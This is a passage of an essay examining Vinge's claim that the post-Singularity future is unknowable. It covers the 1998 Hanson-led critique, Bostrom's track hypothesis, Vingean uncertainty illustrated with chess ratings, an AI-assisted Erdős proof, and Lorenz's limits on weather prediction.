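But chimpanzees made no forecasts about steam engines, whereas people can write down a claim about the year 2100, give it a probability and work out what would follow from it. Vinge (2011) himself observes that humans, more than any other animal, invent ways to outsource cognitive work. Writing takes over some of the work of memory, and money lets us compare very different objects on a single scale. Minds that can extend themselves this way may not have the kind of limit that animals have, or may reach it only at a much higher level. The analogy assumes that superhumans will compare to us as we compare to animals,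 which is the point in dispute.

Someone defending Vinge could reply that a dog doesn't notice which concepts it lacks. We might not notice either if we lacked the concepts needed to understand superhuman affairs, so our confidence that we could grasp them in outline proves little. This is a good reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that foresight is impossible. A dog may know when its owner usually comes home without knowing why she goes out, and people might similarly predict some regular effects of superhuman activity without understanding the reasons for it.

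Vinge (2010), in notes for a later talk, still answered "no" when he asked whether we know more about the world after the Singularity. But he had come to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a better comparison than the rise of humans. This comparison suggests a different obstacle to forecasting. If dozens of new kinds of mind appear within decades, it may be hard to say which will prevail, even if none is far beyond us. Vinge also asks whether the first kinds to arrive will block the others, which would leave less variety to predict.

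### Why an immortal mind has to grow

The essay's most original argument is about the self. Vinge writes that the Singularity, besides ending humanity's central role, contradicts "some of our most deeply held notions of being". To show this, he imagines the best case, in which people become their own successors, those successors treat unaltered people kindly, and a person can live for as long as the universe can be made to last.

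Even then, he argues, a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever. After a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. A mind must therefore grow to live forever, and Vinge asks what fellow feeling it could have, once it had grown great enough, with the soul it once was. It would still contain everything the original was, and vastly more. Vinge compares this to new life growing gradually out of old, as in the biologist Lynn Margulis's theory that cooperation between organisms drives evolution.

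Vinge's comparison to a tape loop, which he credits to a story by Larry Niven, overstates the case. A mind of fixed capacity in a changing world need not repeat itself, since it can forget old things and learn new ones, but it can't keep its whole past. Suppose it has room for 1,000 years of memories. By the age of 10,000 it has lost at least nine tenths of its life, quite possibly including its childhood. A mind that grows can keep everything, but its first century then makes up 1 percent of its memories at the age of 10,000 and 0.01 percent at a million. So Vinge's conclusion is stronger than his premise, because a very long life takes a mind far from its origin whether or not it grows.

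A faster mind would reach the problem sooner. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours gets through 3,000 years of thought in about 26 hours. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

### Egos that copy and merge

The same problem arises much sooner if minds can exchange parts of themselves. Vinge expects extremely high-bandwidth networks, and he thinks a central feature of strongly superhuman beings will be their ability to communicate at variable rates, some far faster than speech or writing. These beings could copy and merge pieces of ego, and their self-awareness could grow or shrink to suit the problem they are working on.

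Bandwidth would make such a difference because it determines how long it would take to copy a mind. Vinge mentions links of 100 bits per second, which would already help stroke victims, and of about a million bits per second through the optic nerve. If a mind contains 10^15 bits, copying it would take about 317,000 years over the slower link and 32 years over the faster one. At 10^15 bits per second, it would take one second. While people in conversation can only describe their thoughts to each other, two minds with the fastest link could hold all of each other's memories, and it would be unclear in what sense they were still separate minds.

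Vinge thinks the new era is too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only limited communication between them. For example, if half of a mind that committed fraud merges with an innocent mind, our laws don't settle how much of the resulting mind is guilty and should be punished.

Other moral judgements don't require counting minds. An hour of agony is bad whether one mind suffers it or it is spread across three. Vinge makes such judgements himself earlier in the essay, where he warns that the post-human era could be "pretty bad" and imagines larger minds with human-equivalent minds as components, some of which do nothing but signal processing.

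Vinge does think some notions of ethics would still apply. One candidate is a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered from Good but could not trace: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. This rule still assumes separate beings who can be ranked. His more radical suggestion is to have rules that distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them.

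Suppose four minds, A, B, C and D, are connected by three links. The A–B and C–D links each carry 10^12 bits per second, and the B–C link carries 1,000. If two minds count as one self when the link between them carries at least a million bits per second, there are two selves. If the threshold is 100, there is one, and if it is 10^13, there are four. Once someone chooses a threshold, the number of selves is definite, though it may change from hour to hour.

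### Bacteria and corporations

Vinge gave a fuller picture of such selves in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?* (1996), an essay for a British science-fiction convention that he also appended to his 1998 replies to critics. He starts with bacteria, which exchange genetic material across a very wide range of types. Winners and losers alike contribute to later solutions, so the boundaries between species almost disappear. He compares the bacterial kingdom to a library holding some 4 billion years of solutions, which doctors encounter when bacteria become resistant to antibiotics.

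His other model is the business corporation. Corporations compete, but few of the participants die, and the losers' knowledge can survive. Unlike bacteria, corporations come in an immense range of sizes, and each can grow or shrink. Vinge imagines a worldwide system of billions of nodes, many of superhuman power. Very large organisms form to work on a complex problem, then break down into smaller "souls", perhaps of only human size, for tasks that need mobility or where communication is poor. Low-bandwidth links separate some nodes enough to give them a knowable identity for a while, but the separations keep changing.

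He finds this picture comforting because it replaces death with sharing, but the comfort depends on whether one counts the knowledge that survives or the individuals that do. Resistance spreads through bacteria partly because antibiotics kill the cells that lack it, so many cells die even though the shared genes survive. When a company fails, its staff survive because they are separate people who can work elsewhere. If the "souls" in Vinge's system are more like the companies than the staff, competition could end many of them even though no knowledge is lost.

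The corporate model is more encouraging for forecasting than Vinge seems to notice. Companies already merge, split and change size, so they lack most of what individuality requires. When two firms merge, the number of firms falls by one, but output may stay the same. Economists can still forecast national output because they use totals that don't depend on where one firm ends and another begins. Forecasters could treat merging minds in the same way.

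### Unknowable minds and uncountable ones

Vinge presents two separate problems as a single strangeness. The first is unknowability. Nobody today may be able to work out what a superhuman mind will want, but the question has an answer, and the mind itself may know it. The second is concept failure. If minds merge and divide every hour by 2200, even a superhuman mind could not say how many persons are alive without a rule for counting them.

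Unknowability and concept failure can each occur without the other. A single isolated superintelligence might be completely baffling but easy to count. If minds no smarter than ours could copy themselves and merge, we might understand each of their thoughts but couldn't count them. The animal analogy, if it works, supports only unknowability, while the argument about ego supports only concept failure and doesn't depend on a gap in intelligence.

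That argument also counts against the opaque wall. In 1996 Vinge wrote that the post-human world is in a sense "beyond human knowing", since its major players will be as gods compared to us, but he then described how they would organise themselves. In the 1993 essay he had said that our best guesses about that world come from thinking about strong superhumanity. Such guesses are compatible with the weak claim but not with the strong one. In 1998 he called a milder version of unknowability "very credible". However, in *Non-Singularity scenarios*, a summary of a talk Vinge gave in 2007, Brand reports that Vinge still considered the far side of the Singularity unknowable.

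If, as Vinge guesses, selves form where communication is fast and separate where it is slow, distance should limit their size. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the Earth along its surface. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do, that would feel like more than 18 hours. A signal from Mars takes at least three minutes, which would feel like nearly six years. On Vinge's account, minds this fast on Earth and Mars should be separate selves, and even one planet might be too large for a single closely knit mind.

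The prediction could also be wrong. Vinge assumes that minds will merge when merging is efficient, but a mind that opens itself to another at full bandwidth may expose itself to theft, sabotage or takeover. Rivals might therefore keep their links narrow, and individuals would stay separate for security. Vinge left the matter open in 2010, when he asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era. He thought that finding or creating an answer might be the most important issue for long-term optimism.

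## The 1998 debate over whether the post-human future is unknowable

In 1998 people who shared many of Vinge's other expectations criticized his idea of an opaque wall in detail. The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine a single point properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, as Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. A two-week discussion followed on the email list of the Extropians, who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the comments in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

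In Vinge's experience, people mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one. He noticed that the symposium's commentators more often accepted that possibility and disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Three theses under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between acceleration (which he called verticality), superintelligence and unpredictability, and thought that Vinge seemed to believe in all three. Bostrom asked whether, if progress became vertical and superintelligence arrived but the results were predictable, we should say that there had been no Singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. He called the question purely verbal, but wanted it settled so that people wouldn't talk past one another.

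The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford objected to the mathematics. He wrote that any singularity disappears once we add a "resistive term" to represent breakdowns, shortages and opposition. For example, the curve y = 1/x could become y = x/(x² + ε²). With ε = 0.001, y falls to −500, then rises smoothly through zero to a peak of 500. But at x = −0.01, the new curve is at about −99 and the original is at −100, so extrapolating from there would fail for both curves.

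So Vinge conceded little by agreeing with Benford. He told another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the greatest weakness of the name "Singularity" was probably that it suggested something infinite.

### Whether anyone could steer

Bostrom's main objection to the strong claim of unpredictability was practical. If it were true, we would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because we couldn't anticipate how our actions would affect the world afterwards.

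Suppose a government could spend $10 billion on testing the first superintelligence before switching it on. If testing would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 60 percent, the money is well spent. On the strong claim, the government has no grounds for thinking that testing changes the chance at all, so it should save the money. People could still have reasons for some choices about timing, because a person who knows nothing about life after the Singularity can still want thirty more years before it.

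The strong claim could still be true despite this objection, and we would then be helpless. But the objection shows that nobody can consistently hold the claim while advising others on how to make the post-human future better. Vinge came close to doing both. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer". During such a transition, he said, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be a matter of life and death, but speculation can save lives only if some of it is right.

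Damien Broderick's comment quoted a related warning from Anders Sandberg that many discussions end with the statement that we can't predict anything about the post-Singularity world, just as religious believers end theirs with the will of God. Hanson repeated the warning, added that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked people for attempting any analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. This complaint is about how the belief in unpredictability affects people, and the belief might still be true. But if people stop trying to forecast, the lack of good forecasts isn't evidence that forecasting is impossible.

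### Unequal probabilities

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and argued that we predict whenever we assign unequal probabilities to possible futures, even if we can't be certain which will occur. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but the evidence justified giving his victory a very high probability. In information theory, two equally likely outcomes leave one bit of uncertainty. A 95-to-5 split leaves 0.29 bits, so a forecaster can remove most of the uncertainty and still be wrong one time in twenty.

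The strong claim, as Nielsen defines it, is flawed because nobody can spread probability evenly over every way of dividing up the future. Suppose a believer gives equal chances to three futures for the Earth's land: mostly forest, mostly desert and mostly machinery. She has then given machinery a one-in-three chance and something else a two-in-three chance, so her probabilities are unequal when the future is divided into those two outcomes. To be coherent, the strong claim has to be that no evidence available today should change the probabilities, whatever they were to begin with, and one piece of relevant evidence is enough to refute that.

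Nielsen looked to physics for evidence of limits on future technology. If relativity holds, faster-than-light signals could carry messages into the past, which is a strong reason to think that no technology will send such signals. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, so people can still discover limits on future machines without new physics.

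Nielsen also cited a limit from computer science. He reported a proof that no computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding a circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A short description can cover 2^400 gates, since 400 bits are enough to number them. Evaluating those gates one by one would take about 8 × 10^22 years, even at 10^90 calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for the capacity of the whole universe.

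Vinge had earlier claimed that people would be able to reach any objective goal, but he conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

Nielsen admitted that such limits are "arguably not so interesting", and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions. But some of the limits are useful. Quantum cryptography relies on the fact that an eavesdropper can't copy the signals, so anyone who wants to keep a secret from a superintelligence has a reason to use it, provided the equipment works as designed. This is practical knowledge about a post-Singularity world, so it counts against the strong claim even if that claim is restricted to useful knowledge.

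A defender of Vinge could say that the real difficulty is imagining the possibilities, which comes before predicting which of them will happen. *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the Extropians list in July 1998, distinguishes between these two problems. People in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving bodies for later revival. According to the post, Vinge's worry was about imagination. A forecaster can allow for this by reserving, say, 60 percent of her probability for things nobody has thought of and dividing the other 40 unevenly among the possibilities she can list. On this weak version of the claim, her forecast still contains information, though less than if her list were complete.

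Nielsen also questioned whether superintelligent machines would take over every area in which people care about being dominant. He pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria both have a good claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they occupy such different niches. If machines wanted something we don't use, large parts of human life might stay as predictable as before. Vinge liked the comparison with bacteria and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star. But he feared that "second and third rate superhumans" would still be stuck here with us.

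### Predicting from values

Bostrom made predictions about behaviour as well as physical limits. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, which he suspected might not happen, he thought economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

The first forecast conflicts with Vinge's 1993 suggestion that we see no aliens because civilisations past their own Singularity are too strange for us to interact with. If Bostrom is right, such civilisations should be easy to detect, since a wave of colonisation moving at half the speed of light would cross our galaxy in about 200,000 years. The lack of any sign of them therefore suggests that either no nearby civilisation reached a Singularity or those that did never spread. In his replies, Vinge allowed that the silence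 would be better explained by intelligent species destroying themselves than by the Singularity.

Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the "track hypothesis". He argued that people will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. It will then keep those values, because greater intelligence gives it no reason to replace them with worthier ones, and its technology will let it rearrange matter to suit them. Each set of values that influential people might plausibly hold at the time therefore defines an end state, which contains as much as possible of what they value. Bostrom expected history to enter a track leading to one of these end states and follow it to the end. If so, we could predict the far future just by working out what the creators of superintelligence will want.

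The word "only" leaves out four conditions. The forecaster must identify the right values, the creators must transfer them correctly, the superintelligence must keep them, and no rival may interfere. If each condition has a probability of 0.8, given the earlier ones, the forecast has a 41 percent chance of coming true. At 0.4 each, the chance falls below 3 percent. Bostrom recognised that a serious mistake could produce unintended values, and gave the example of a superintelligence that turns the universe into park benches. Later work on lock-in examines how long such values could last. The hypothesis also moves much of the uncertainty back into human politics, where forecasters have a poor record.

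Even someone who knew the values might not know what world they would produce. Bostrom asked what physical arrangement would maximise pleasure, and what that pleasure would feel like. He accepted that posthumans (beings whose capacities far exceed ours) might be as incomprehensible to us in this respect as we are to goldfish. But people can predict behaviour even when they cannot imagine the experience behind it.

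The track hypothesis can avoid counting individuals only if the superintelligence has certain values. A superintelligence that maximised total pleasure would have a fairly definite aim whether the pleasure belonged to one mind or a billion. One that maximised average happiness per person would first need a rule for what counts as a person, and different rules could lead to very different universes.

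Yudkowsky's comment came closest to defending the strong claim. He argued that people unknowingly apply default assumptions to the future, and that these rest on evolution, everyday physics or the game theory of mortals, none of which will survive. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or "more than one abstractable agent". If not, Bostrom's forecast about rational competitors would have nothing to apply to, which is a case of concept failure, but the forecast about expansion would be unaffected.

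Yudkowsky also proposed a useful test: anyone who argues about life after the Singularity should be able to program the argument into a blank-slate AI. An argument that computers will need energy would pass because it relies only on physics, while an argument that posthumans will live in families would fail because it depends on how humans happened to evolve. But if some forecasts pass, the strong claim that the post-human future is unknowable is false. Yudkowsky made a forecast himself when he wrote of the Earth and Sun being reshaped into computing elements.

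### Goldfish and insects

Vinge had compared humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans. Hanson replied that whether one creature can understand another doesn't depend only on how much cleverer the other is. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between fairly general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so they should be able to understand the general nature of minds more capable than their own.

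Hanson granted that the best account of the new minds might need concepts that nobody has yet. He saw little reason to doubt that people could develop such concepts or follow an explanation of them, and noted how much they had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. Groups can also understand things that no single member does. Hanson concluded that our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon.

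Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, argued that many humans can act as universal computers, able to carry out any procedure given enough time and memory. A superior mind would then differ from ours as a computer with more memory differs from one with less, not as a computer differs from a wristwatch. In practice, however, a person could still be too slow to follow such a mind. A person working through one step per second would need 32 billion years to follow what a machine does in one second at 10^18 steps per second.

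Understanding an event is also different from predicting it, since an explanation that comes after the event doesn't help a forecaster. Hanson's argument removes the best reason for thinking that the post-human future must be unknowable, but it doesn't show how much of it anyone can predict.

Finney (1998), a programmer who posted to the list, considered the analogy from the insects' side. Insects probably don't understand anything, he wrote, but their instincts amount to a model of the world, and we can ask whether it works on humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, which protects them from people with nets. Lice, fleas and roaches thrive around humans. By analogy, we might predict some simple features of posthuman behaviour, but not the details, which would be hard to predict for the same reason as a stronger chess player's moves.

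Finney's insects had an advantage over us because natural selection tested their instincts over countless generations, many of them in the presence of humans or similar animals. Nobody has tested a model of posthumans. Even with tested instincts, a butterfly that avoids every net can still die when a farmer sprays the field. Both the insect and the forecaster are in danger from whatever their models leave out, and neither can tell what that is.

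Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view, only points that gave him an intuition against it. One was that higher technologies might allow styles of cognition radically different from ours, a point Hanson quoted back to him. Vinge made the weak claim that, at the very least, progress in a superhuman world would be "qualitatively different (and less knowable)" than in the past. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, although over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

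He described a superhuman whose self-aware part is no deeper than a human mind. It would make decisions much as we do, but with extraordinarily good "intuition", because a vast unconscious system would sort information for it. People might understand what such a being wanted and still be unable to predict what its intuition would produce.

In a post to the list discussion (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Sullivan answered that companies already work like this. A chief executive's decisions draw on more preparation than any one person could do, and Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. On this view, superhuman beings had arrived long before. Sullivan added that direct links between brains could dissolve human beings into a soup of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output.

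### A billion years or a few

On 7 September Hanson told the list he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't mean "unknowable" literally. He thought the central issue was now timing. Most thoughtful people, he believed, would agree that if our descendants survived and kept improving their technology for another billion years, their world might be very hard for us to envision. Vinge expected superhuman machines within decades, and a comparable transformation within a few years after that. Both men accepted that foresight has a limit, but someone planning 50 years ahead would need to consider it only on Vinge's timescale.

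Hanson took Vinge to be arguing that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and offered two counterexamples. Progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years ending about a century earlier, though human brains ran no faster. Since then, computers had become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had not increased much. In his original comment, he had also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence produces a one-time jump in output. If such a gain raised output by half in an economy growing at 3 percent a year, the economy would stay larger but would still grow at 3 percent.

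Finney replied that computers might not matter much until their total power passed some threshold. Hanson answered that even if total computing power set the pace of growth, the economy might double only every two years, which he wasn't sure was fast enough for Vinge. Even at that rate, output would grow 32-fold in a decade, and most earlier long-range economic forecasts would be useless.

The philosopher Max More also expected a slower change, "a Surge, not a Singularity". Human scientists haven't been able to make themselves much smarter, so he saw no reason why machines with human-level intelligence should do so at once. However fast the machines thought, they would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations.

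In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt about the step to superintelligence the best objection raised. He answered that a machine that understood its own design could rewrite itself, which people can't do with their brains. He expected the machine's progress to stall and then jump, but conceded that More could be right.

In reply to More, Vinge imagined a law that could prevent the Singularity. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of that power adds the same amount of effectiveness. He didn't claim the law was true, but in his list post of 16 September he ranked a failure to manage software complexity as the second most likely outcome, after a very sudden takeoff.

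None of this shows whether superhuman minds would be intelligible, and a surge could end in a world as strange as Vinge's. However, people could watch each stage of a surge and revise their forecasts before the next. That helps those who can wait, but not someone who has to commit for fifty years at the outset.

When Vinge restated his position on the list, Hanson wrote "Uncle" and gave up. Hanson had hoped to examine a specific thesis, but Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans. The complaint is fair. "Less knowable" is much easier to defend than "unknowable", partly because Vinge never said how much less knowable the future would be.

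### Whose horizon?

Alexander Chislenko, who was designing a model economy of independent software agents, doubted that there would be a single break. He thought people always focus on whichever trend is about to peak and see all of history as preparation for it. The trend was first population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer speed. He recalled calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

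Vinge agreed about the habit but thought computing deserved special attention because it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence. Chislenko had anticipated this argument, writing that if we can model a small insect now and have a million times the memory and speed in 40 years, we will get only "a lot of very fast insects" unless someone also finds better ways to design minds.

Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity" because a horizon depends on the observer, has many possible points of entry and keeps moving. He thought the horizon had already arrived for most people, since they had no useful model of the society they lived in. His view fits the weak claim, because he also thought research groups might meanwhile predict that society better than anyone had before.

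It also means that neighbours could have different horizons. Sandberg asked in his comment whether fast growth would drive groups apart more quickly than trade and learning could bring them together. He thought a small group was unlikely to get far ahead in every field, because it would lack some of the necessary specialists. Vinge could imagine something like a third world spread through every country, perhaps city block by city block.

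Michael Lorrey told the list that the horizon recedes as people become more intelligent, so nobody will ever reach it. In his reply of 19 September, Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see a horizon rather than a singularity. But he objected that the word "horizon" implies that the same observer persists throughout the change. He gave the example of a four-cell embryo that becomes a child. In some sense the child includes everything the embryo was, yet it would be odd to say that the embryo's horizon had moved. Vinge thought the idea of a persistent self would be even harder to apply to minds running as shifting processes on a network.

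Chislenko had already suggested a way to cope with this. Changing something beyond recognition, even by improving it, looks much like destroying it, and he called such change "death forward". He advised people to discard the outdated concept of static identity and "think of yourself as a process". That works for the embryo, since embryo and child are stages of one process. It helps less if the process joins another or splits in two, since both descendants of a split can claim to continue it.

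Chislenko proposed "teleological threads" instead of persons as the units of the post-human world. Each thread would be a chain of systems that create one another for a sequence of purposes and use temporary assemblies of small parts to carry out those purposes. A forecaster who tried to count threads instead of people would still have to decide where one thread ends and the next begins, because purposes contain other purposes, as building a telescope includes grinding its mirror.

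## Chess engines and weather: two known limits on prediction

Participants in the 1998 debate argued mostly by analogy, and none could calculate how much foresight people would lose. Chess and weather allow some calculation. A weak chess player can't predict a strong one's moves but can predict who will win. Meteorologists can't forecast the temperature in Paris on a particular day next year but can be confident that July there will be warmer than January.

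### Predictable results from unpredictable moves

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played chess far better than its programmers. In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky points out that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves. The programmers could in principle have worked through its calculations by hand, but not in time to be useful.

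The programmers did know that Deep Blue would try to win. Yudkowsky calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", in which we become less confident about an intelligent program's exact actions but more confident about their outcome.

He illustrates it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. For each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random using your probabilities. In any position, you expect the same moves with the same probabilities from both players, but you think Deep Blue is much more likely to win. A strange move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas a strange move by RandomBlue is probably bad. Your forecast of the result therefore comes from knowing that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win, rather than from your forecasts of the moves.

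The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, turns this kind of confidence into numbers. If a player's rating is D points higher than her opponent's, her expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The last column of the table shows how much uncertainty about the winner remains, assuming no draws.

| Rating lead | Expected score | Remaining uncertainty |
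|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

The moves remain very hard to predict. If a spectator has an even chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, her chance of guessing forty in a row is about one in a trillion.

### Goals and rules

To forecast the winner, we need to know the engine's goal. An engine with an 800-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.99, but this falls to about 0.7 if there is a 30 percent chance that someone has secretly set it to lose. Making the engine stronger barely helps, because it would also become better at losing. So however capable a mind is, we can't be more confident that it will bring about a particular outcome than we are that it wants to.

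The forecast also requires fixed rules. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of a novice who can't imagine every move a chess program might make, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. In the real world, nobody has a complete list of the possible actions. At the other extreme, games such as noughts and crosses are so simple that people already know the best play, and a superintelligence could not improve on it.

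Unlike a chess engine, a superintelligence acting in the open world might have neither a known goal nor fixed rules. There would also be no record of earlier contests with us from which to calculate an Elo rating.

Yudkowsky thinks we could still learn something about a mind whose goals we don't know. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that they carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. But in this example we already have the machine to examine. To make a forecast, we have to assume that minds with very different goals will all need energy and materials. That assumption is plausible, and it supports predictions such as Bostrom's that a superintelligence will expand into space, but we can't use it to predict whether people will survive the expansion.

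A system's designers may know more than outside forecasters. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that whoever builds a smarter successor has to approve its design without knowing exactly what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could confidently approve its design because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

People can also come to understand something they could not have predicted. Chess players often work out afterwards why an engine's surprising move was good. A mathematical proof from January 2026 shows that people can even be certain a result is correct before they understand it.

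The proof solved one of the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that it was the first of these regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. Kevin Barreto, who ran the systems, got an informal argument from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Harmonic's Aristotle system used it to produce a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The problem concerns how far a + b can exceed n when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, with conditions that exclude easy cases. The proof shows that, for any chosen multiple of log n, gaps of about that size occur for infinitely many n.

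Such checks matter because AI systems produce many bad proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a report by Google DeepMind that only 6.5 percent of 200 graded candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct". But a computer checks only the statement it is given. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that proving a weakened version of a conjecture doesn't settle the intended one. Barreto's first proof, announced on 4 January, had this problem. The question on the Erdős Problems website was vague, and members of its forum decided that he had solved only part of it. Aristotle produced a proof of the agreed version on 6 January.

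Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to translate a simplified version of the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics. The main idea is to find a number that produces many carries when doubled in certain prime bases. (In base 10, doubling 678 takes three carries and doubling 123 takes none.) A counting argument shows that such numbers exist. The mathematician Carl Pomerance, whose earlier work used similar methods, told forum members on 11 January that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his own argument.

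This supports Hanson's view that people can follow explanations of ideas they didn't think of themselves. But it is an easy case, because the proof was close to existing human work. A much longer proof could pass the same check and remain hard to understand for years. Mathematicians could still use the theorem before they understood the proof, as a chess player can bet on an engine without understanding its moves.

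A forecaster in December might have predicted that AI would soon solve an Erdős problem, but she could not have predicted every step of the proof without finding the proof herself.

### How weather errors grow

In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained a limit on weather forecasting that doesn't depend on differences in intelligence. Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere, obeying the same laws, eventually become very different. Observers who can't tell which of the two states the atmosphere is in can't predict which future will follow.

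In the simplest model, errors double at a constant rate. If the initial error is e₀ and the doubling time is τ, the error reaches the largest tolerable size, e₁, after

t = τ × log₂(e₁/e₀).

If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by 40 days. Each extension requires far more precision than the last, but the formula sets no final limit.

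Prediction has a final limit if measurements can only be so precise. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, enough to turn an atom-sized error into a disk-sized one. Nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom, so even a superintelligence couldn't predict the thirteenth bounce.

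### Lorenz's finite horizon

Lorenz had already proposed a more severe limit for the atmosphere. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he argued that two slightly different states would, within a finite time, differ as much as two chosen at random, and that reducing the initial difference could not extend this time.

His argument depends on the range of sizes in the atmosphere, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. Errors in small motions grow faster than errors in large ones and then spread to the larger scales. Let T be the time that errors take to spread from motions half the size of the largest to the largest themselves. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, explain that with the distribution of energy Lorenz assumed, each step down in size takes 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63, times as long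 as the one above it. Even if errors begin at an infinitely small scale, they reach the largest after

T + 0.63T + 0.40T + 0.25T + … ≈ 2.7T.

If each step took half as long as the one above it, the total would be 2T.

If T is five days, the limit is about 13.5 days. Eliminating errors from the ten largest steps achieves 99 percent of that. Making the measurements about a thousand times finer, through ten more halvings, adds only three hours. In the simple doubling model, a thousandfold improvement always adds 20 days.

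With the values Lorenz chose, the model limited prediction to about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, argue that Lorenz meant this finite limit by the butterfly effect, although many people use the phrase for any sensitivity to small changes.

The barrier may not be absolute. If motions at small scales had little enough energy, every step would take about the same time and the series would have no finite sum. Leung and colleagues also cite a proof that in two-dimensional fluids with viscosity, or internal friction, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if she makes the initial error small enough. They conclude that the finite limit appears when small motions have enough energy and a model fails to capture the tiny scales at which viscosity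 takes over. Capturing those scales in the real atmosphere remains practically impossible. In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) is also cautious, writing only that "it seems" nobody can predict beyond a fixed horizon.

In practice, slight errors in measuring large-scale winds are a bigger problem for forecasters than butterflies. Durran and Weyn (2016), in *Thunderstorms Do Not Get Butterflies*, found that in Lorenz's model an error of about 0.003 percent in the largest-scale winds degrades a forecast as much as knowing nothing about motions 38 metres across. The large-scale error spreads quickly to small scales and then back up. A forecast could therefore fail because of a slight error in well-measured winds, even if forecasters tracked every butterfly.

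Recent work with AI weather models has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of a model called GraphCast until it reproduced the weather of 2020 as closely as possible. This cut its average error at ten days by 86 percent, and its forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But they made the adjustments using the weather that followed, which a forecaster doesn't have. The same starting conditions reduced another model's errors by at most 21 percent, so many of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's faults.

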